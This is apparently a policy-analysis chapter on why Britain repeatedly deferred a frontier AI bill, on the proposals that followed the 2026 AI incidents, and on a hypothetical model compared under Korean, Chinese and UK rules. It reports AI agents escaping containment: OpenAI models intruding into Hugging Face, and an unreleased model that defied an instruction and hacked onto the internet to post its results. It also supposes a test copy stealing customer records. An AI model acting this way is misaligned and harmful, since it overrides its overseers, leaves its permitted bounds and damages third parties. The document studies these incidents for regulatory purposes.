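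## Why the British bill was repeatedly deferred

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who planned the bill, said it would hold AI companies to a code they had already accepted. Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons and could have passed such a short bill quickly. But press reports in 2025 described two postponements, and by the end of that year ministers had stopped promising a bill, explaining little of this in public.

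### The dates

- 17 July 2024: The King's Speech promised to look for suitable legislation, without a date.
- 26 July 2024: Kyle said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", as PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) recalls. No bill or consultation followed that year.
- 6 November 2024: Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within the next year.
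- 3 December 2024: Kyle told a House of Commons committee that "the time has come" to put the voluntary code for frontier AI on a statutory footing, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with an AI bill of his own, writes in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that a draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024, but nothing appeared.
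- 24 February 2025: The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported the first postponement. Ministers no longer planned to publish the bill before the summer.
- 7 June 2025: The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025) reported the second. The government still repeated its commitment at London Tech Week that month, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*.
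- September 2025: Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary. The government had not yet published even a consultation.
- 17 November 2025: A minister told the House of Lords, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records.
- 3 December 2025: The same Commons committee asked Kendall whether there would be an AI bill. She said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). The chair replied, "That sounds like a no."
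- 13 May 2026: The next King's Speech contained no AI bill, as Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, reported.

Reports of the November 2024 speech differ on when Kyle promised to present the bill. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which reprints Financial Times text, says he promised it in the current parliament, which can last until 2029. Tech Monitor says he promised it in the parliamentary session then under way, which ended in spring 2026. Both also say that legislation would come within about a year, a deadline the government missed.

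In her December 2025 answer, Kendall rejected a kind of bill that Kyle had not wanted either. He had told the committee he opposed legislation that "tries to name every possible use" of AI. Computing reports that he also assured companies his bill would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everyone adds an extra provision. His original plan would have suited her preference for acting in specific areas quite well, but the bill had grown by then.

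### Donald Trump's return to office

In December 2024 Kyle told the committee that nobody could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and five weeks later the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill as they sought to align with his administration. A Labour source told the newspaper that the government was reluctant to do anything that could make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

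In the same month, Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive regulation" in Europe at the Paris AI summit. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that Trump had described European fines on technology companies as "a form of taxation". Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, was among those who expressed concern about delaying the bill to please the Trump camp.

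The timing fits this explanation, but the account of the motive comes from unnamed Labour sources. The draft that Holmes mentions was already late before Trump took office. Kyle made his November promise the day after the US election, so the prospect of a Trump presidency did not immediately deter him. Britain also did not avoid every rule that American companies might dislike. In December 2025 Kendall said she would legislate if necessary to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which already applies to American platforms.

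This last point weakens the explanation less than it might seem. Rules to protect children online have many supporters in Britain and apply to thousands of services. A frontier AI law would apply to a handful of companies, almost all of them American, and few British voters would notice if it were never passed.

If the government deferred the bill to stay aligned with Washington, it should have hesitated for as long as Washington opposed such laws, and it did hesitate until at least May 2026. British ministers should also have avoided open disagreement with Trump about AI safety, but this fits less well with later events. By November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, was calling for international guardrails that Trump had dismissed, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

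### How copyright enlarged the bill

In September 2024 the AI minister, Feryal Clark, said she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" to clarify how developers could use copyrighted works for training. Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that she later corrected herself. The government was holding round tables with AI companies and creative businesses, and she thought they might agree by the end of the year. Instead, in December the government opened a consultation on letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Many musicians, writers and publishers opposed the proposal.

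The dispute then held up another bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the two Houses of Parliament sent back and forth. It became law on 19 June 2025 with very few provisions on AI and copyright, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Instead, the Act gave the government nine months to report on the options. On 7 June, the Guardian had reported that the delayed AI bill would be "comprehensive" and would probably cover copyright as well as safety.

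Including rules on training data would probably have slowed the bill, because they would have set the creative industries against the AI companies. Ministers could not finish drafting those rules until they had decided how far to satisfy each side. A bill with only a few duties on frontier developers would have avoided this delay, since those duties had no large group of opponents in Britain.

Copyright cannot explain the February delay, however, which the Guardian attributed to Trump and investment. It also explains little of the delay after December 2025, because by then Kendall had moved the subject to four working groups on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider protection for creators. Kendall (2025) gave Parliament a progress statement on 15 December, and she had promised a full report by 18 March 2026. If copyright had been the main obstacle, the short safety bill could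 have returned in the King's Speech in May, but it did not.

That speech, which set out the government's programme for the new session, did not include a bill to enact the opt-out proposal either. Kendall had already described her approach as a "reset" and said that no country had a perfect solution.

### Growth as the first priority

Ministers stated this motive openly. Kendall told the committee that her "No. 1 priority is growth". She cited a forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, that AI could raise productivity by 0.2%, and an International Monetary Fund estimate of 1.5% a year. A year earlier, Kyle had told the same committee that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion investors committed at a government summit was directly related to AI. Kanishka Narayan's title, Minister for AI Opportunities, also reflected this motive (Joint Committee on Human Rights,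 *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The King's Speech of May 2026 reflected this priority. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes a Regulating for Growth Bill that would create sandboxes, where companies could test AI products in real settings under controlled conditions. The briefing notes justify the sandboxes by citing sectors where existing rules slow innovation. The government therefore found parliamentary time for AI but used it to ease rules. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour author blames "competing priorities" for the delay of the frontier bill, which is consistent with this choice.

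The government's growth agenda hardly changed between the promise of the bill and its delay, so it cannot explain why the plan changed early in 2025. Kyle wanted his department to contribute to growth when he promised the bill, and Kendall described their priorities as "completely in alignment". A government that wants growth can also have reasons to pass a law, because companies may invest more readily if they know the rules. City AM describes regulatory uncertainty as one of the biggest drags on growth. The growth agenda probably better explains why nobody revived the bill than why ministers first postponed it.

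### New ministers

Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025, and Kendall, who had not made his promises, replaced him as head of the technology department. Within three months, she gave the answer that the committee's chair took as a no. Hersey (2025), in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, understood her to mean that no overarching bill would come in the session starting in mid-2026. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) credits Politico with first reporting that the bill looked very unlikely.

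Both postponements happened under Kyle, so his departure cannot have caused them. His successor, Kendall, could have revived the bill as easily as dropped it, and PoliticsHome published an appeal for her to revive it. Still, the change of minister may have made it easier to abandon a promise that had become awkward.

Political instability probably played a small part in the May 2026 deferral. *The King's Speech* (2026), from the industry association techUK, mentions speculation about Starmer's leadership and warns that some bills might not survive the period. But the government announced several digital policy bills anyway. If turnover were the main cause, the plan should have changed again once a new prime minister had settled in, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* still reported no movement under Burnham in September 2026.

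### Voluntary testing, foreign developers and the missing disaster

The remaining explanations concern whether a law was needed or would be useful. Kyle said in November 2024 that the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code". If companies were already giving AISI their models, ministers could postpone the bill with no immediate loss. But in the same speech Kyle promised to make the agreement binding, and he treated its success as a sign that companies would easily accept a law. The view that testing was working therefore made delay easier to accept, but it did not lead him to prefer delay in 2024.

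It also predicts that ministers would act once testing stopped working. When AISI lost access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, the government tried diplomacy first. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause giving it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world.

That clause is also evidence against the idea that Britain held back because most frontier developers are abroad. British law can impose conditions on foreign companies that sell services in Britain, as online safety law does, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Kyle knew that the bill would mainly concern American models, and ministers did not cite jurisdiction as a reason for delay in any of the statements described here. The developers' location probably mattered indirectly, because regulating American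 companies risked an argument with Washington.

The lack of a visible disaster may have allowed the delay, because warnings about loss of control were easy to put off before the summer of 2026. Kyle had called losing control of advanced AI potentially "catastrophic" at the Munich Security Conference, according to City AM, but no particular event forced him to act. Later events partly fit this explanation. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thought it took a cyberattack on a government department and a letter from AISI officials to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. But the lack of a disaster does not explain why ministers changed their minds, since Kyle had been ready to legislate in 2024 without any such attack.

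### South Korea, California and New York

South Korea depends on trade with the United States and wants an AI industry at least as much as Britain does, but it passed the AI Basic Act. California has more to lose than Britain if AI companies leave, because many of the leading ones are based there, but it passed a frontier law. New York did too. Its legislature was advancing the bill in the same month that Britain postponed its own for the second time, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025).

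This comparison weakens several explanations for the deferrals. All three places legislated before the incidents of summer 2026, so legislation did not require a disaster. Korea made rules for developers that were almost all foreign, so it did not require a large domestic industry either. Korea's National Assembly also passed its Act twelve days after impeaching the president, which was a much greater upheaval than a British reshuffle.

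A government that prioritises growth can still pass a frontier AI law. Korean legislators put the safety duty in an act that mostly promotes the industry, while Britain planned a separate safety bill that offered companies little in return. That may have made the British bill easier to drop when growth became more urgent.

British ministers reportedly added copyright to the bill, and combining it with safety probably caused delay. The copyright dispute did not have to hold up a safety law. When members of South Korea's Assembly raised copyright in training data, the ministry left the issue to later legislation, and the Act passed nine days later.

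The comparison does less to weaken the explanation about Trump. Korea's legislature passed its Act 25 days before his inauguration, while Britain was still drafting its bill. Korea kept the Act after he took office, though it is unclear whether American pressure influenced the grace period on enforcement. Even so, a government can leave a promised bill unpublished more easily than it can repeal an act. California and New York legislated under Trump, but unlike Britain they do not negotiate tariffs with him.

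Another possible explanation, though a weak one, is that ministers thought voluntary testing was sufficient. Britain's AISI was already testing frontier models in 2024, when its Korean counterpart had only just opened, so British ministers could believe they already had much of what a law would provide.

South Korea and Britain also differ in how they pass laws of any kind. Individual members of the Korean Assembly introduced the bills that became the Act, and most of those bills came from the opposition. In Britain, the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and Mondaq notes that bills from individual members rarely become law. Holmes introduced an AI bill in 2023, but it did not pass. A hesitant British government can therefore stop a frontier AI law by not acting.

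### The case for waiting

The case for waiting predates the Labour government. In February 2024 the Conservatives accepted that highly capable models would probably need binding rules eventually, but warned that rules made too soon could "fail to effectively address risks, quickly become out of date, or stifle innovation", according to Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, supported getting a bill right but gave similar reasons for care. It said there was no consensus on which risks were most pressing and major uncertainty about how to evaluate future systems.

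In a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour government says most AI should be regulated where people use it. Data protection, competition and equality law already apply, and the government has promised to strengthen the regulators. In the meantime, AISI studies the most serious risks. The government says it "will not hesitate to act" if the evidence suggests more is needed.

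The argument for waiting is a serious one. A British bill written in 2024 might well have relied on training compute, which has since become a less reliable proxy for capability. AISI can replace an outdated test within months, but updating an outdated law would require Parliament to find time for a new act, unless ministers had powers to change the rules themselves. Legislating early can also produce a law with little effect, as in Korea, where the safety duty applied to practically no model when it took effect. A poor law can also be worse than none if it satisfies the demand for action but leaves a company's most dangerous work untouched. On this view, Britain kept its options open and used the time to build one of the world's best testing teams.

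Critics reply that the government has never said what evidence would be enough. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability a month before a King's Speech with no AI bill. Speaking about policy in general, Kendall had told the committee that "if you waited until you had perfect evidence you would probably never act". Rules on how people use AI do not cover a frontier model that is still in the laboratory. Kyle's plan would have at least partly addressed the worry about outdated rules by giving legal force to an existing code and leaving the science to AISI.

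In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) rejects "wait and see" altogether and wants a law that covers every sector. In Computer Weekly, he points out that the government itself has said it needs legislation on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and its proposed AI Growth Lab. He describes regulators that lack money and AI expertise. He also quotes Gaia Marcus, director of the research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, who warned that waiting turns into "whack-a-mole". City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that more than 100 parliamentarians called in December 2025 for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The technology department replied that AI was already regulated and its framework could keep pace.

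The critics are right that the government has not set a threshold for action, which seems the weakest part of its case. But they do not all want the same law, and neither Holmes nor the LabourList author proposes the short bill that Labour promised. Holmes's bill is broad and would face many of the disputes that slowed the comprehensive bill, while the LabourList author wants to ban the pursuit of superintelligence.

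### What the opinion polls can support

Critics often say that the public is on their side. City AM reports these results from polling by YouGov in 2025:

| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want audits of powerful AI systems | 96% |
| Want a power to shut down unsafe AI | 95% |
| Want approval before companies train frontier models | 90% |
| Support a UK AI regulator | Nearly 80% |
| Want AISI to have statutory powers | About 75% |
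| Trust technology executives to act in the national interest on safety | 9% |

Holmes cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% support an independent regulator. Neither City AM nor Holmes gives the sample size, fieldwork dates, question wording or how respondents were selected. The two figures for a regulator differ by about ten points, and differences in any of these details could explain the gap.

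When nearly everyone gives a poll the same answer, the question usually mentioned a benefit but no cost. Few people will say they oppose a power to shut down unsafe AI. Such polls make it unlikely that ministers dropped the bill because voters disliked it. But they do not show that many voters would change their vote over it, and the government's behaviour suggests that it did not expect them to.

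### Ranking the causes

The evidence supports a rough order, based on how well each cause fits the timing and the comparison with other governments.

| Rank | Cause | What it best explains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment with Trump and fear of losing investment | The delay of February 2025 | Unnamed Labour sources for the motive; public dates for the timing |
| 2 | The decision to add copyright | The delay of June 2025 | A press report for the wider bill; public record for the dispute |
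| 3 | The growth agenda | The choice of bills in May 2026 | Ministers' statements and the King's Speech |
| 4 | Confidence in voluntary testing and existing law | Why delay seemed safe | Ministers' statements |
| 5 | New ministers | The end of the promise in late 2025 | Public dates; the effect is an inference |
| 6 | No visible disaster | Why there was little pressure to act | Inference, with some support from later commentary |
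| 7 | Developers outside British jurisdiction | Little, except through the first cause | Inference |

The first two reasons rank closely, and the first is less secure because it depends on the Guardian's unnamed sources. Without those sources, growth would rank higher, since ministers stated that aim openly and the May 2026 programme followed it. But growth does not explain the change between December 2024 and February 2025, because Kyle wanted it just as much when he told the committee that the time had come for a law.

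## British proposals after the AI incidents of 2026

If the British bill had stalled mainly for lack of a visible disaster, ministers would have been expected to revive it after July 2026. On 16 July, five days before OpenAI spoke publicly about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, the government told the House of Lords that it would "legislate where we need to" and preferred "context-specific regulation", according to the record published by Westminster Brief. The table shows what followed.

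| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal effect on AI developers by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Alex Sobel introduces a bill to ban superintelligence | None; the government opposes it |
| 14 September | The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill | None; a recommendation |
| 12 October | The AI minister announces a unit for incidents involving AI agents | None |
| Autumn | Peers propose a "kill switch" for AI | None; the government rejects it |
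| 18 November | A Commons committee calls for an AI safety bill and a regulator | None; a recommendation |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham proposes four international guardrails | None |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already before Parliament when the incidents happened. Once in force, it would be binding, but mostly on companies other than frontier AI developers.

### A bill to prohibit superintelligence

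Stan (2026) explains in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that Sobel, a Labour MP, used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by its possible effect on the state. An AI system counts if it can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition has no compute threshold that could become outdated. But a developer cannot calculate in advance whether a planned model will meet it, and once a finished model clearly does, the ban has failed. The draft therefore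 also controls what it calls precursors:

- **Resources**, starting with computing power. The Home Secretary could designate suppliers, who would have to record who uses their computers, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.
- **Skills**, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, all with little human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in these skills, for instance by filtering training data.
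- **Accelerants**, starting with automated AI research. Intentionally working towards AI that does such research with "material autonomy" would be a crime. A developer could avoid the ban by having a person approve the goals and methods before each material stage.

An individual who broke the main prohibition could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Inspectors could test a model without letting the developer watch. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop work for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule.

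The provisions on skills would affect much more than superintelligence. The draft treats any activity designed to materially improve one of these skills as helping to develop superintelligence, and a model that gets better at programming may well get better at hacking too. A developer that did not intend this could still be reckless, though prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable person would not have gone ahead. A British laboratory would find it hard to train a better general-purpose model without legal risk. AISI might also need to be careful when it fine-tunes models to test how well they can hack, because the draft binds the state and contains no general exemption for research.

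The ban would cover Google DeepMind's work in London but not work carried out wholly abroad, such as a training run in Texas. The draft therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold ministerial meetings on it twice a year.

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government refused to back it but said it was "exploring" targeted action (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill, but he did not change the government's position.

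Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November. That debate apparently did not take place, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on this subject. The usual reason is lack of time, which is also why private members' bills rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Only a few Fridays a year are available for these bills, and if the House does not reach one before time runs out, a single MP can postpone it by calling "Object". Westminster Brief's record of one sitting in 2025 shows MPs doing this to one bill after another, and postponing the debate on a climate bill until May 2026. Judging by the later debate and the normal procedure, Sobel's bill was probably postponed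 in the same way.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, these organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that do less than the rules require would face tougher fines.

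The reporting duty falls on the organisations attacked, not on AI developers. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would have to report the intrusion, but the developer would not, even though it might be the only one able to identify the agent. As in the Hugging Face case, the authorities might learn little about the source from the victim's report alone. A developer that runs a data centre might have to report an attack on it, but that duty would not cover an attack by the developer's own model on someone else.

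Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, linked the bill to AI on 12 October. In a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced that the government would strengthen its cyber defences with frontier AI, establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and consider how the bill could better protect essential services against new threats. He gave a speech the same day at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. In the written statement, he said Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks, but these measures prepare the state for an incident without obliging companies to prevent one.

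The clause that Smith reported in October would give ministers powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, and could go further if Parliament passed it. Such powers would let ministers intervene in particular cases, but would not require every developer to test its models or report an escape. No 10's early December summary of the bill does not mention such a clause.

Members of both Houses proposed emergency powers over AI. By June 2026, before the incidents, Sobel had tabled an amendment titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. It covered emergencies in which an AI system used by a data centre caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important networks. Peers who have sought changes on AI include Lords Tarassenko, Holmes and Birt. Mondaq describes a proposal from peers that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data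 centres if they posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

The government rejected this proposal. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is true of a model running in another country, but it is a weak objection when an agent is attacking hospitals from a data centre in Britain, because switching off the data centre could limit the damage even if copies kept running abroad. A more serious difficulty is that the data centre may also host services that hospitals need, so any law granting this power would have to set out how ministers should weigh the harm from the attack against the harm from the shutdown.

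At the start of December the bill was still before Parliament. The government also planned an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover its own services, which implies that they did not yet. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, had just suffered a serious cyberattack, and the bill as it stood would apparently not have required the department to report it.

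### Two committees call for legislation

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, wanted a much broader law than Sobel did. Its September report called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator because of the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights", as quoted by Mondaq. Such a bill could deal with discrimination and privacy as well as loss of control. It would also attract every dispute about AI, which Kyle had wanted to avoid.

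The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier AI. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, so its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is hard to dismiss as opposition politics. The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that people and businesses will not adopt technology they do not trust. By that reasoning, a safety law would support economic growth, which is the government's main priority.

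The report identifies ten gaps. The remedies in the table below come from the report and the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

| Gap in British law | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Ministers decide, using AISI's evidence |
| No legal power to obtain models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
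| No independent check of safety claims | A regulator that can require one |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Safeguards during development, not just after release |
| No required safety evidence before release | Independently scrutinised assessments, repeated after material changes |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Reports of incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a model | Powers to delay, prohibit or suspend it |
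| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for such models |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for reporting concerns |

Labour's original plan would have dealt mainly with access to models, so most of the other gaps would have remained even if Parliament had passed it.

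The committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. AISI would provide technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Companies may speak more openly to AISI's scientists if those scientists cannot punish them. But Britain would have to staff two teams from the same small pool of specialists, unless the regulator relied on AISI for most of its testing.

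The regulator would be able to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. South Korea's ministry can suspend a service, and China's internet regulator can delay a public launch, but neither the AI Basic Act nor the Chinese filing procedure lets an official pause a training run because of its risks. Powers over testing would also be relevant to incidents like those of summer 2026.

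These powers would help only if the company was within British jurisdiction. The committee acknowledges that the most advanced models come mostly from companies based outside it, in the United States and China. The regulator could pause a training run in London and keep an American model out of the British market, but it could not prevent a model from escaping during a test in California. If a Chinese developer published a dangerous open-weight model, the power to prohibit deployment would have little effect on people who had already downloaded it.

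The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report, so a formal response was not due until mid-January 2027. A day after the committee published its report, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led the Commons debate on advanced AI and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Backbench debates let MPs press ministers but do not change the law.

### What Burnham promised

Burnham came closer to an answer on 30 November, twelve days after the report, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. He sent the committee a letter on AI the same day. At the hearing he read from a letter to him dated 29 November, in which AISI warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI called its view highly uncertain. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’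 without new rules*, Burnham told the MPs that AI was at a "tipping point".

He wants international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks to governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

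He hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". Britain chairs the group in 2027 and will host its leaders on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI was to publish proposed technical standards before an earlier G20 meeting in Miami.

Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. The latest Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These decisions direct ministers and public money, and a later prime minister can reverse them without a vote in Parliament.

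Burnham did not commit himself to a frontier AI law. In No 10's account of his proposals, the only legislation he promises is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. Two of his guardrails, on incident reporting and independent checks, address nearly the same gaps that the business committee wanted a British act to close, but he proposed them as part of an international agreement that does not yet exist.

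### Whether international agreement should come first

Critics can fairly say that developers have no new duty after five months of warnings. The business committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents or give access to models before release. It also says that seeking an international agreement must not delay domestic safeguards.

The government has practical reasons for seeking international agreement first. A British law cannot stop a dangerous training run in another country. Companies would find one common standard easier to follow than many national ones, and Britain might have more influence as a broker than as a regulator of other countries' companies. The US export controls of June 2026 also showed how easily the US government can override a company's agreements with the British government.

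But the Manchester Compact is a doubtful substitute for a law. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Its members include the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press, 2026), and China, which wants the United Nations to take the main role. Even a binding treaty would generally need an act of Parliament before it could impose duties on companies in Britain. If ministers waited for the summit before drafting a bill, it would be very unlikely to appear before 2028.

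The argument for waiting is strongest for a ban on superintelligence, because a ban in one country would mostly move the work elsewhere. It is much weaker for incident reporting, because a British duty to report an escaped agent would not conflict with any agreement Burnham has proposed and would give him an example to show the other governments.

### How much the incidents changed

The incidents made AI more prominent in British politics. In September Louise Haigh, the First Secretary, spoke of "huge risks to our national security" without the right guardrails, though Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said people should have confidence in Britain's safeguards (LBC, *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter was a little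 more open than the government's July statement, but it contained no specific commitments.

Some of the proposals also predated the incidents. Sobel had already proposed emergency powers, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in Parliament. The events of the summer brought these ideas a larger audience and helped produce new ones, such as the business committee's detailed plan for a regulator.

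Burnham's position seems to have changed most after the attack on the DWP. The Week quotes the Financial Times as calling that week a "significant shift" for a prime minister who had treated AI as a largely peripheral issue. This fits the view that governments act after disasters, especially disasters at home. The attack may also help explain why he did not propose duties on developers. Burnham said its speed and nature indicated that someone had used AI tools, and investigators had not established who was responsible. Better defences are an obvious response to such an attack, whereas an agent's escape draws attention to the laboratory it escaped from.

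Five months is also a short time to pass a British law, and the incidents were much less serious than the disasters that usually lead to new safety rules. A worse incident could still lead to legislation quickly, and ministers could now work from the committee's plan. They would probably also face less industry resistance than in 2025. IBTimes UK reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published principles for AI legislation in November that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators.

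On 2 December an interviewer asked Narayan about the risk of AI causing human extinction. He said he was "incredibly worried about it", according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. His long-term answer was for Britain to build the technology itself and shape it according to British values.

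## One frontier model followed through the three systems

Suppose a company called Marlow trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the Korean threshold. A model with 600 billion active parameters would reach that total if trained on about 56 trillion tokens, and renting the chips would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Marlow first uses the model internally, as an agent that writes code and runs experiments, and its engineers find that it can carry out serious cyberattacks. Marlow adds safeguards and releases the model as a public chatbot. Two months later, Marlow learns that a test copy left its closed environment and took customer records from a logistics company's servers.

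The real incidents of July 2026 also began with models the public could not use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a second OpenAI case, disclosed a day before the company's statement on Hugging Face. OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

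The table places Marlow in Seoul, then Shanghai, then London, under the rules of early December 2026. It assumes that the model counts as state-of-the-art in Korea and leaves out general criminal and data protection law. A dagger (†) marks an answer based on interpretation, official practice or a draft instead of settled text.

| Stage and country | Who must be told | Evidence owed | Who may stop the model | Largest penalty |
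|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, South Korea | Probably nobody yet† | Probably none yet† | Nobody | Probably none† |
| Training, China | Nobody | None | Nobody | None |
| Training, UK | Nobody; AISI by agreement | None | Nobody | None |
| Internal use, South Korea | Probably nobody yet† | Probably none yet† | Probably nobody† | Probably none† |
| Internal use, China | Nobody | None | Nobody | None |
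| Internal use, UK | Nobody; AISI by agreement | None | Nobody | None |
| Public release, South Korea | MSIT† | Results of risk work on the whole life cycle† | MSIT, but only after launch | 30 million won, for disobeying an order |
| Public release, China | Provincial and national CAC offices | Security assessment, documents and test accounts | CAC, before launch† or after it | Removal of the service; fine of up to 100,000 yuan† |
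| Public release, UK | Nobody; AISI by agreement | None | Nobody | None |
| Incident, South Korea | MSIT, within 24 hours† | Reports on the response, cause and damage† | MSIT, for the chatbot; perhaps also for testing† | 30 million won, for disobeying an order |
| Incident, China | Perhaps the cybersecurity authorities† | Unclear† | CAC, for the chatbot† | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases† |
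| Incident, UK | Nobody; AISI by agreement | None | Nobody | None |

### Training and internal use

Marlow finds the danger during internal use, when none of the three systems clearly requires it to tell anyone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how AI companies use their own most advanced systems, concludes that this practice appears to be ungoverned. It examines more than 20 American and European legal texts to see whether their wording could cover internal use under some interpretations. The Korean Act needs the same examination.

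The Act's definitions suggest that Marlow is not covered. According to Shin & Kim, an AI developer under the Act is someone who develops AI and provides it, and Marlow has so far provided the model only to its own staff. The law firm ZwillGen says in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that internal use for experimentation, testing or reference is excluded.

But Marlow's agent also writes code that the company uses every day, and it is hard to call that an experiment. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft decree exempted AI from the transparency duties if a company used it only for internal business. That exemption would have been unnecessary if the Act never applied to internal use. The ministry's safety guidelines also address foreseeable risks throughout a system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry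 of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*.

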